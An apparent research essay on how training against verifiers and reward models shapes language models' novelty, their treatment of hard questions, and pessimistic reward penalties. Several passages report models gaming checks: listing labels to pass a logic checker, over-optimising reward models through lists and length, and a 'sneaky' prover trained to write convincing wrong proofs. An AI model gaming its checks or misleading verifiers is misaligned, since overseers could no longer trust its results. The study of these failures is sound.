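Most of the results OpenAI released on 372 open problems in October were not counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 that were, or 21%. Counterexamples would be weaker evidence of new ideas, because they can sometimes be found by trying many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had already noted in August that models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples.

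Some of the ideas, as well as the theorems, seem to be new. In May, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the counterexample's core technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. They could hardly have done so if the counterexample had been a lucky find with no idea behind it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits all 372 of the October papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use elsewhere once they understood them.

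Other solutions apply known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer recognised the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both solutions deeply creative. Much of human mathematics also works this way, so the reuse of known ideas seems a poor reason to deny that the solutions are new.

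### What the companies have disclosed

The 2026 results show that systems built on language models can produce work that is new to the world. They don't show how much of this ability comes from training against a verifier, because the companies have said little about how they trained the models. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) cites OpenAI's description of the October model as unreleased and internal. Leech and colleagues report that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Alpöge describes the mathematics and the collaboration with Claude, but not how Anthropic trained it.

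RLVR probably played some part, given how widely developers use it. But the models also learned from a vast mathematical literature, and may have imitated worked solutions from people or other models. Nobody has published how likely the base models were to find these proofs, so we can't tell whether the proofs were new to the base models.

Lean's role in training is also unknown. According to OpenAI's August announcement of ten results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised them. A proof that passes Lean may therefore come from a model trained against some other verifier, and from a search that Lean didn't guide.

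The reported compute is too small for a weak model to have succeeded through an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, which would be 10 to 200 attempts if an attempt took 100,000 tokens. The finished model must therefore have had a fair chance of finding a workable approach to the problems it solved, but it could have gained that chance at any stage of its training.

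### Writing without a sound checker

No program can confirm that an essay or a poem is good, so people or judge models must score them. A judge model might score its own output above better work by people. That bias would make it unlikely to abandon its first idea. If developers used it as the verifier, training would reinforce the kind of work it already produces.

Models heavily reuse the same words and phrases in creative writing. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms, from haiku to free verse, on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral 3 family of models began 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush". Asked for a haiku about prison, models from two companies began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

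Matthews and Hamilton also measured how much of the poetry came from the most common 1% of words. This share was 46 to 62% for the models and 25% for 1,442 published human poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50% of the models' rhymes and 12% of those in the human poems. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat because each model wrote tens of thousands of poems. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. Published poets are also a demanding standard.

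The models could use a wider range of rhymes than they usually did. Each used at least 9,800 different rhyming pairs, most of them rarely. Some of the rare words were mistakes, such as "unrelentless", which the Qwen models used in 20 poems, and losing these would do no harm.

The poetry study can't show that a verifier caused the repetition, since it tested only finished models. It also measures variety more directly than novelty. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, come closer to measuring novelty by asking people how original and surprising individual responses are. They test a way to make a finished model more original without retraining it:

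1. Run the model on prompts that call for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and on prompts that don't, such as "Be precise".
2. Score each of the model's weights by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals it receives.
3. Select the weights that score near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.
4. Increase those weights by a fixed proportion.

People then rated unusual uses for everyday objects that six small models had suggested, without knowing which versions of the models had been altered. They rated the altered versions' suggestions higher on originality, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, and on surprise, by 0.43, but found them less useful. One altered model proposed making a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood, which raters found highly original and surprising but not very useful.

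This suggests that finished models can be more original than they are by default, much as verbalized sampling recovers variety that models no longer show. The study doesn't show what suppressed the originality, because it includes no base models. The outputs also became less useful, so increasing novelty isn't enough on its own. A model needs some way to tell good unusual ideas from bad ones, which a sound checker provides in mathematics.

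### Is the verifier the difference?

Models may produce original theorems but repetitive poems because developers can train them against reliable verifiers in mathematics, while verifiers for poetry reward work that looks good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

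The resources needed for a check may matter as well as its reliability. Researchers can test whether a new way of training models works, for example, but each test may be an expensive experiment, whereas a model can check a step in a formal proof often and with little compute.

A verifier can also help without affecting training, by discarding failed attempts during a search and then showing readers which results to trust. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's ideas is sound. In mathematics, a checker can find the sound one, and readers see a new theorem. In an essay or a research plan, the same model gives its first idea, which is usually poor. The model would then look far more original in mathematics even if its ideas were equally good elsewhere.

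Selection adds to this effect, because readers see the successes, while the poetry figures cover nearly everything the models wrote. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a 9% success rate. A low success rate on hard problems is compatible with a model that usually produces no good new ideas, though this doesn't make the successes less new.

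The tasks and models also differ. An open problem comes with a precise statement that people have already judged worth solving, and a mathematician also steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis. A request for a poem specifies much less about what would count as a success. The mathematical results came largely from internal models, while the poems came from models that anyone can download. Models have also read more widely in mathematics than any one person, which may help them apply a trick like Sauer's in distant fields. That advantage comes from their training text and doesn't require a verifier.

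People judge novelty differently in mathematics and poetry. Mathematicians admired a model's use of Sauer's trick on two unrelated problems because each theorem was new, but readers call it lazy when a model uses "light" in half of its poems. If we judged proofs by how often they reuse a technique, the mathematical models might also look repetitive, but nobody has measured this reuse for the 2026 results.

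The verifier most likely acts as a filter that makes rare good ideas usable, and it is unknown how much training adds to this. Companies could measure training's contribution by training two copies of one base model, one with RLVR and one only on worked solutions, and giving both the same open problems, number of tokens and checker. If the RLVR copy solved problems that the other didn't, the difference would be due to its training. If the two did equally well, their success would be due to the checker's role in the search and to what the models had learned from existing mathematics.

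## Whether hard questions are neglected

The open problems that AI solved in 2026 were hard by any standard, so training against verifiers doesn't always stop models from tackling hard questions. But "neglect" could mean several things. A model might never learn to solve hard problems, it might decline or hedge, or it might answer an easier question instead. Each behaviour would have different causes:

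| Behaviour | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| Never learning to solve hard problems | No sampled answer earns a reward, training on other questions does damage, or the verifier rejects correct answers |
| Declining or hedging | A wrong answer costs more than "I don't know", or raters prefer cautious answers |
| Answering an easier question | The verifier checks something easier than what the user asked for |

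### The missing signal

GRPO provides no learning signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a question with probability p gets all of them wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. At 50%, under 1% of groups are all wrong or all right.

The signal also disappears on very easy questions, but this matters little because the model has almost nothing left to learn from them. Larger groups help on hard questions, but only to a limited extent. With 64 samples per group, 53% of groups still contain no success when the success rate is 1%, and 99% contain none when it is 1 in 10,000.

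When a group does contain a success, GRPO can still misjudge how much better than average a right answer is. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis showing that GRPO underestimates this advantage on hard questions and overestimates it on easy ones. This happens because only groups with both right and wrong answers count. If the true success rate is 1%, a right answer is 0.99 better than average. But a group with one success in eight has an average reward of 0.125, so the right answer looks 0.875 better, which is slightly too low. If the true success rate is 99%, a right answer is only 0.01 better than average, but in a group of eight with one failure it looks 0.125 better, more than ten times the true figure.

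A model can also stop learning when it succeeds too rarely to get a training signal. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on worked programming solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then trained each version with GRPO. More fine-tuning raised accuracy on one try before GRPO, but lowered the best pass@10 that GRPO reached from 80.6% to 48.1%. By step 200, accuracy on one try had fallen to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups of attempts contain no success. The test used only 40 problems, and a larger DeepSeek model with the same training didn't collapse.

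A model can still learn from a question it solves only 1% of the time. Over 20 passes with eight samples each, it has an 80% chance of solving the question at least once, and practice on other questions may raise the rate. Models can also learn from failures, as in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues that penalised wrong answers on problems with no successes.

### When successes don't help

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tested whether a model learns a hard problem once it has sampled some right answers. They trained each of three small models on mathematics three times and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They counted a problem as unlearned if the model found at least one right answer during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end.

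| | No right answer in at least one run | Right answers, but unlearned in all runs | Learned in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 21.9% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% |

The remaining problems had different outcomes in different runs, so a complete lack of reward explains many of the failures but far from all.

To give the model more right answers to learn from, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem and reused earlier successes, so that every group of eight contained exactly one right answer. The unlearned problems still didn't improve. Using groups of 64, training the model to imitate correct solutions and removing the KL penalty didn't close the gap either.

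They suggest that the model represents these problems poorly. To test this, they compared the weight changes that different problems called for. Easy problems called for similar changes, so progress on one should help with others. The unlearned problems called for changes unlike those for any other problem, even other unlearned ones. Many of the solutions marked correct for these problems also contained incoherent or wrong steps, so reinforcing them doesn't teach the model a sound method. With longer training, the model suddenly improved on some of these problems while its accuracy on new problems fell, which looks like memorisation.

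Extensive extra training before reinforcement learning did help, making the changes for hard problems more like those for the rest. This suggests that, for some hard problems, preparing the model better matters more than improving the verifier. The three models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the shares could be quite different in larger models.

### How filtering favours easy questions

Developers who filter and imitate have a related problem, because most of the accepted answers come from easy questions. Suppose a training set has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard questions, which the model solves 80%, 30% and 5% of the time. The model writes four answers to each, and a perfect verifier accepts only the correct ones. On average it accepts 320 answers to easy questions, 120 to medium ones and 20 to hard ones, so hard questions supply only about 4% of the training examples.

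The imbalance grows if the developer drops every question that has no accepted answer. A question survives a round with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is 99.8% for easy questions, 76% for medium ones and 19% for hard ones. If success rates stay the same, the set changes like this:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard questions' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| After round 1 | 100 | 76 | 19 | 10% |
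| After round 2 | 100 | 58 | 3 | 2% |
| After round 3 | 100 | 44 | 1 | Under 1% |

The verifier makes no mistakes here. In practice, training should raise the success rates, so questions are dropped more slowly, but a dropped question can't return even if the model becomes able to solve it. Developers can avoid this by keeping failed questions in the pool and sampling more answers to them, which takes more compute.

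The share of easy questions can grow even when hard ones aren't neglected. In the training run by Yuan and colleagues, problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight came to dominate because it had learned to solve them.

### Damage from training on other questions

Training on easy questions may also make a model worse at hard ones. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, call this negative interference. When training updates a model on answer y to question x, the log-probability of an answer y′ to another question changes by approximately

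η · A · K,

where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage of y. K measures how well the weight changes that would make y more likely line up with those that would make y′ more likely. If K is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely.

During GRPO training, the model became steadily less likely to produce the correct solutions that the base model had written, and its pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Performance improved mostly on problems whose correct solutions were already likely, and tended to fall on problems whose correct solutions were unlikely.

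Nguyen and colleagues also found a strong correlation between interference and the fall in pass@128 between checkpoints. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both probably grow with the amount of training between the checkpoints. Old solutions can also become less likely just because the model has changed its wording.

A more convincing example involves Qwen2.5-Math, which can reason in words or by writing code. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so RLVR favoured it. Code had worked better on Minerva's science questions, but after RLVR the model used code less there too, and it solved fewer of those questions when given many tries.

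Interference probably doesn't explain the unlearned problems that Chen and colleagues found. If a problem has little in common with the rest, training on the rest should have little effect, good or bad, on the model's performance on it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy called SELF, which trains only on problems where the model's default answer is wrong. It also adds a forward KL penalty to preserve what the model could already do. On Minerva it gave these results:

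| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one try | pass@256 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one try | pass@256 | Llama-3.2-3B, one try | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8% | 70.7% | 11.6% | 66.9% | 8.3% | 49.3% |
| GRPO | 24.0% | 65.1% | 29.4% | 60.7% | 15.8% | 50.7% |
| SELF | 23.1% | 68.8% | 30.4% | 71.7% | 17.0% | 57.4% |

Across these models and four benchmarks, SELF always beat GRPO when the model had many tries, and it beat the base model in 9 of 12 cases. With one try, it was less accurate than GRPO in 7 of the 12, usually by a small margin. SELF directs training towards harder problems, but the model still can't learn a solution it never samples.

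### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

Another obstacle is that a verifier without an answer key often rejects correct answers to hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. It also caught fewer wrong answers as the model writing them grew stronger, falling from 68% to 17% of them.

In the original study, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judged one another's answers without an answer key. The study measured a question's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Gupta and Joshi attribute both findings to one verifier, but the findings seem to come from two. The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 occurred when Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers written by Qwen3-32B instead of Llama-3.1-8B.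 The analysis of wrongly rejected answers used verdicts from GPT-4o.

The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On a hard question, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which can lead it to reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some may have been reasonable, because the study counts a response as correct if its final answer matches the key. A verifier that rejects a lucky guess for its bad reasoning is therefore marked wrong, and lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the right answers on hard questions.

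How well verifiers caught wrong answers depended more on which model wrote them than on how hard the question was. Wrong answers from weak models contain contradictions or arithmetic errors that are easy to spot, while those from strong models are more likely to follow coherently from one early mistake.

The training signal depends on how much more often the verifier accepts right answers than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of wrong answers at every level of difficulty, then with the rejection rates above, the difference is 69 percentage points on the easiest quarter of problems but only 21 on the hardest. The hardest problems therefore provide less than a third as much signal as the easiest.

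Using a more capable verifier may not help much. On hard mathematics problems, the verifiers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even among those that were better at solving problems. Zhou and colleagues tested the verifiers on fixed sets of answers, so it is unknown how large these errors would be during training. An answer key avoids the problem because the verifier no longer has to solve the question.

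### The cost of checkable answers

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), after finding that training for correctness alone made solutions harder to follow. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school-level word problem. They were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after correctness-only training than on those it wrote before, especially for questions it couldn't reliably solve.

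Their method, a prover-verifier game, repeats these steps:

1. Train a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The solutions come from a larger model, the prover, including versions from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles, which the prompt selects. The "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
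3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The version that worked best gave a reward of −1 to any solution that the verifier rated less convincing than average, even if the solution was correct. This directly trains the model towards outputs that its verifier is confident about.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training and were more often correct. But the prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the original figures as 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it.

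That gap is an average over school-level problems, so it doesn't show that the model got worse at the hard ones in particular. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the gap may also overstate the loss in performance, because the model had to use the same text to work out the answer and explain it.

Kim and Lee separate these two jobs. They train a solver only for correctness, then train a second model to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the original game may have done badly partly because the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, so it isn't clear that their method keeps the benefit of the original game.

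### Guessing instead of declining

Correctness rewards discourage models from neglecting hard questions by declining to answer them. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with a chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining.

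With such a reward, GRPO trains the model to guess. If one of eight answers is right, four are wrong and three are "I don't know", the right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven has −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. On a hard question, the model learns only from the few groups that contain a right answer. This incentive to guess fits the finding in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that RLVR makes models more overconfident.

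Declining to answer can improve a model's expected score only if wrong answers lose points. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such a threshold in a test's instructions, so that the model can decline when its confidence is below it.

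Hedging is more plausible under RLHF, because raters may prefer a cautious answer to a definite one that could be wrong. A model trained only on correctness has no such reason to hedge, and is more likely to answer too readily than too cautiously.

### Answering an easier question

Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case of avoidance. In a set of logic tasks, models had to find a rule that explained the labels on some examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A checker designed to close this loophole kept the gap between measured and real success near zero. Making the original checker more certain about the labels wouldn't have helped, because the models had exploited a difference between what the task required and what the checker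 tested.

### Training on what can be checked

Some hard questions never reach the training set because developers can't reliably check the answers. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. The most suitable tasks have objective answers that developers can check quickly, accurately and in large numbers. It also helps if the check can rank solutions by quality, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

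The law predicts that models will neglect questions that are hard to check, which aren't always the ones that are hard to solve. Experts may fail for decades to solve an open problem in mathematics, but Lean can check a formal proof of it. By contrast, anyone can propose a plan to reduce crime in a city, but finding out whether it works could take years. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, although nobody outside the companies knows how much of that success came from training against verifiers.

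How easy a task is to check also depends on what the verifier knows. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models invented facts and found that they could recognise a fact before they could recall it, so for a time they could check answers they couldn't give. But after the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct, so they would reward outdated answers if used as verifiers.

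Developers therefore have to decide what to do with tasks they can't check well. They can leave them out of training and hope that skills learned from mathematics and code carry over. They can use a judge model, which may reject many of the best answers to the hardest questions. Or they can check only the easy part. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but a model trained on that check alone would learn to cite real cases without learning to argue well.

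## Penalising answers the verifier is unsure about

When a task has no answer key, developers sometimes deliberately train a model toward answers that its verifier, a reward model, is confident about. They lower an answer's reward in proportion to the reward model's uncertainty about it, an approach called pessimism. This is meant to stop the model from learning to give answers that the reward model overrates.

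### When a higher score means lower quality

Pessimism is a response to reward over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a set-up that later studies copied. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses instead, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

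When Gao and colleagues kept whichever of n samples the proxy scored highest, the gain in gold score followed the curve a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

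Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose each score is the sum of the true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. True quality then rises, on average, by half as much as the score, so harder optimisation still helps. For quality to fall, the errors must either not be normally distributed or depend on the kind of answer.

How far a model can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it supports about twice the divergence and 1.4 times the gain.

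### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves, but it doesn't account for where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

Suppose the base model's reward exceeds any high value t with probability 1/t². A new model behaves the same way, except that for one chosen t it raises this probability to 1/t. Its average reward rises by at least about 1, because about one in every t answers gets a reward above t. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.006 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00001 at t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore gain reward while staying very close to the base model, and if the extreme rewards are errors, its answers are no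 better than before. With a light tail, where the reward exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, raising that probability to 1/t produces a divergence of about 1 at either value of t.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. Rewards from one, Starling, looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, but the results on random tokens were ambiguous. Rewards from the other also looked light-tailed, though they tested it only on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards, but these were so improbable that using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen so far. A bounded reward, such as a judge's probability of "yes",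 rules out this kind of failure, though not over-optimisation in general.

### Combining several reward models

To penalise uncertainty, developers first have to estimate it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant method. An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train separately, and the spread of their scores serves as the estimate of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of turning the scores into one reward:

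- **Mean:** the average score. This isn't pessimistic, because one badly mistaken member can still raise the reward.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
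| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mean favours the answer that divides the reward models, while both pessimistic rules favour the one on which they agree.

### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with distribution p:

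1. Let an imaginary adversary replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The effective reward is the lowest total of average reward and cost that the adversary can reach.
2. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards.
3. Substituting this choice gives an effective reward of −β · log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over p.
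4. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)).
5. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves μ − σ²/(2β).

The formula in step 3 gives the mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to zero. The Gaussian result is the mean-minus-variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

Take an answer A that the reward model knows well and an answer B that looks better but is much less certain:

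| | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective reward at β = 0.5 | Effective reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Answer B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0 |

If the base model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, training on the means would favour B by 2.7 to 1, but training on the effective rewards favours A by about 665 to 1. The effective rewards favour B only when β is above 0.75.

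Here β sets the weight of both the KL penalty on the language model and the penalty on the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both for simplicity, and note that the two can differ. They probably should differ when β is small. At β = 0.001, a common setting for the KL penalty, B's effective reward would be −79, even if no reward model in the ensemble scored it below zero. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few reward models. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

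### What ensembles fix

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with ensembles of five reward models, again using a gold reward model in place of people. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules, including the mean, beat single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, so averaging probably accounts for a good part of the gain.

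In reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between reward models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when training used their mean score, but by only about 20% when training penalised variance. The variance penalty therefore kept the language model among answers on which the reward models agreed.

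*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. It compared ensembles of reward models that started from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the outputs chosen using the separately pretrained ensemble above the starting model's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble that shared a pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as the pessimistic rules, so having varied reward models mattered more than penalising their disagreement.

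The trained models still exploited errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training, an assistant used them in about half of its responses. Summaries doubled in length, but those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same mistaken way far from their training data.

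Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't correct an error they all share. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on a growing ensemble approaches training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero. But if every member overrates lists by 0.3, their average will also overrate lists by 0.3, however many members there are.

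A single reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train one that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. The model is uncertain about an answer if that answer's reward distribution overlaps heavily with those of other answers. The language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell when it was trained with a standard reward model. Penalising answers the reward model was uncertain about let the win rate improve for longer and reach a higher peak.

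### The cost to unfamiliar answers

The argument that pessimism suppresses good new ideas has four premises:

1. A reward model is less certain about answers unlike those it learned from.
2. The penalty depends on this uncertainty and not on whether the answer is good.
3. Some unfamiliar answers are good.
4. Training makes an answer rarer if its reward falls relative to the rewards of other answers.

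If all four hold, pessimism makes some good answers rarer than training on the mean would. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, want the penalty to grow as an answer becomes less like the training data. They aim to block low-quality answers, but the penalty would also apply to good answers that are unlike that data.

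Ensembles are often no more uncertain about unfamiliar answers than about familiar ones. Sun and colleagues tested an ensemble on ordinary chat and on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions and Japanese text. Its uncertainty was about the same on all of them, so a penalty based on it can't single out unfamiliar answers. Their own reward model was more uncertain about the unfamiliar material. A penalty based on its uncertainty is better at catching errors, but also more likely to fall on good answers of an unfamiliar kind. Better estimates of uncertainty could therefore make the loss of novelty worse.

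The penalty also matters only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model is equally unsure about every answer to a legal question, the penalty lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and GRPO's comparison within the group cancels it. The penalty disadvantages an unusual answer when the same question also has familiar ones. In the example above, B's mean would have to be 0.75 higher than A's for the two to tie after the penalty at β = 0.1, which is impossible if rewards can't exceed 1. At β = 0.5, a lead of 0.15 would be enough.

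Uncertainty can also come from differences in taste. If half of the raters love a joke and half dislike it, reward models trained on different raters will give it different scores, and a penalty on variance will favour a joke that everyone finds acceptable. The raters' disagreement isn't evidence that the joke is bad, and more data wouldn't remove it.

Some pessimistic methods restrict the model even more directly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several language models on separate parts of the preference data. The combined model gives each response the lowest probability that any of them gives it, apart from some rescaling. If four models give a response a probability of 10% and the fifth gives it 0.1%, the combined probability is based on the 0.1%. The method provably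 competes with any policy that the data cover well, but the guarantee doesn't extend to good answers outside the data.

However, training without pessimism could be worse for variety. An assistant that puts half its responses into lists has narrowed because of over-optimisation, and a penalty that prevented this would preserve variety. Pessimism might increase variety compared with a run that continues past its peak, but reduce it compared with a run that stops there.

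Pessimism also doesn't have to keep a model close to its starting point. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores to the responses it would itself select, while still predicting human preferences. Choosing summaries with this reward model raised the win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning against it worked well without a KL penalty, and the resulting model had moved far from the data. A good model can therefore have a high KL divergence, but a high divergence isn't evidence that its answers are varied. For example, a model that always gives the same answer has a divergence of 6.9 if the base model gave that answer a probability of 1 in 1,000.

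No published study appears to have measured diversity or novelty under pessimism, so the size of the loss is unknown. The nearest work is *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which argues that a model should respond to uncertainty about the reward by giving varied answers. For example, if a user might want either a pun or a dry joke, offering one of each is better than a bland joke that suits neither taste. The method trains on a distribution of reward functions instead of adding a variety bonus to a single reward function. One could test the loss directly by training one model on an ensemble's mean reward and another on its pessimistic reward, stopping both at the same level of quality, and counting the effective modes among each model's good answers.

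### Seeking uncertain answers

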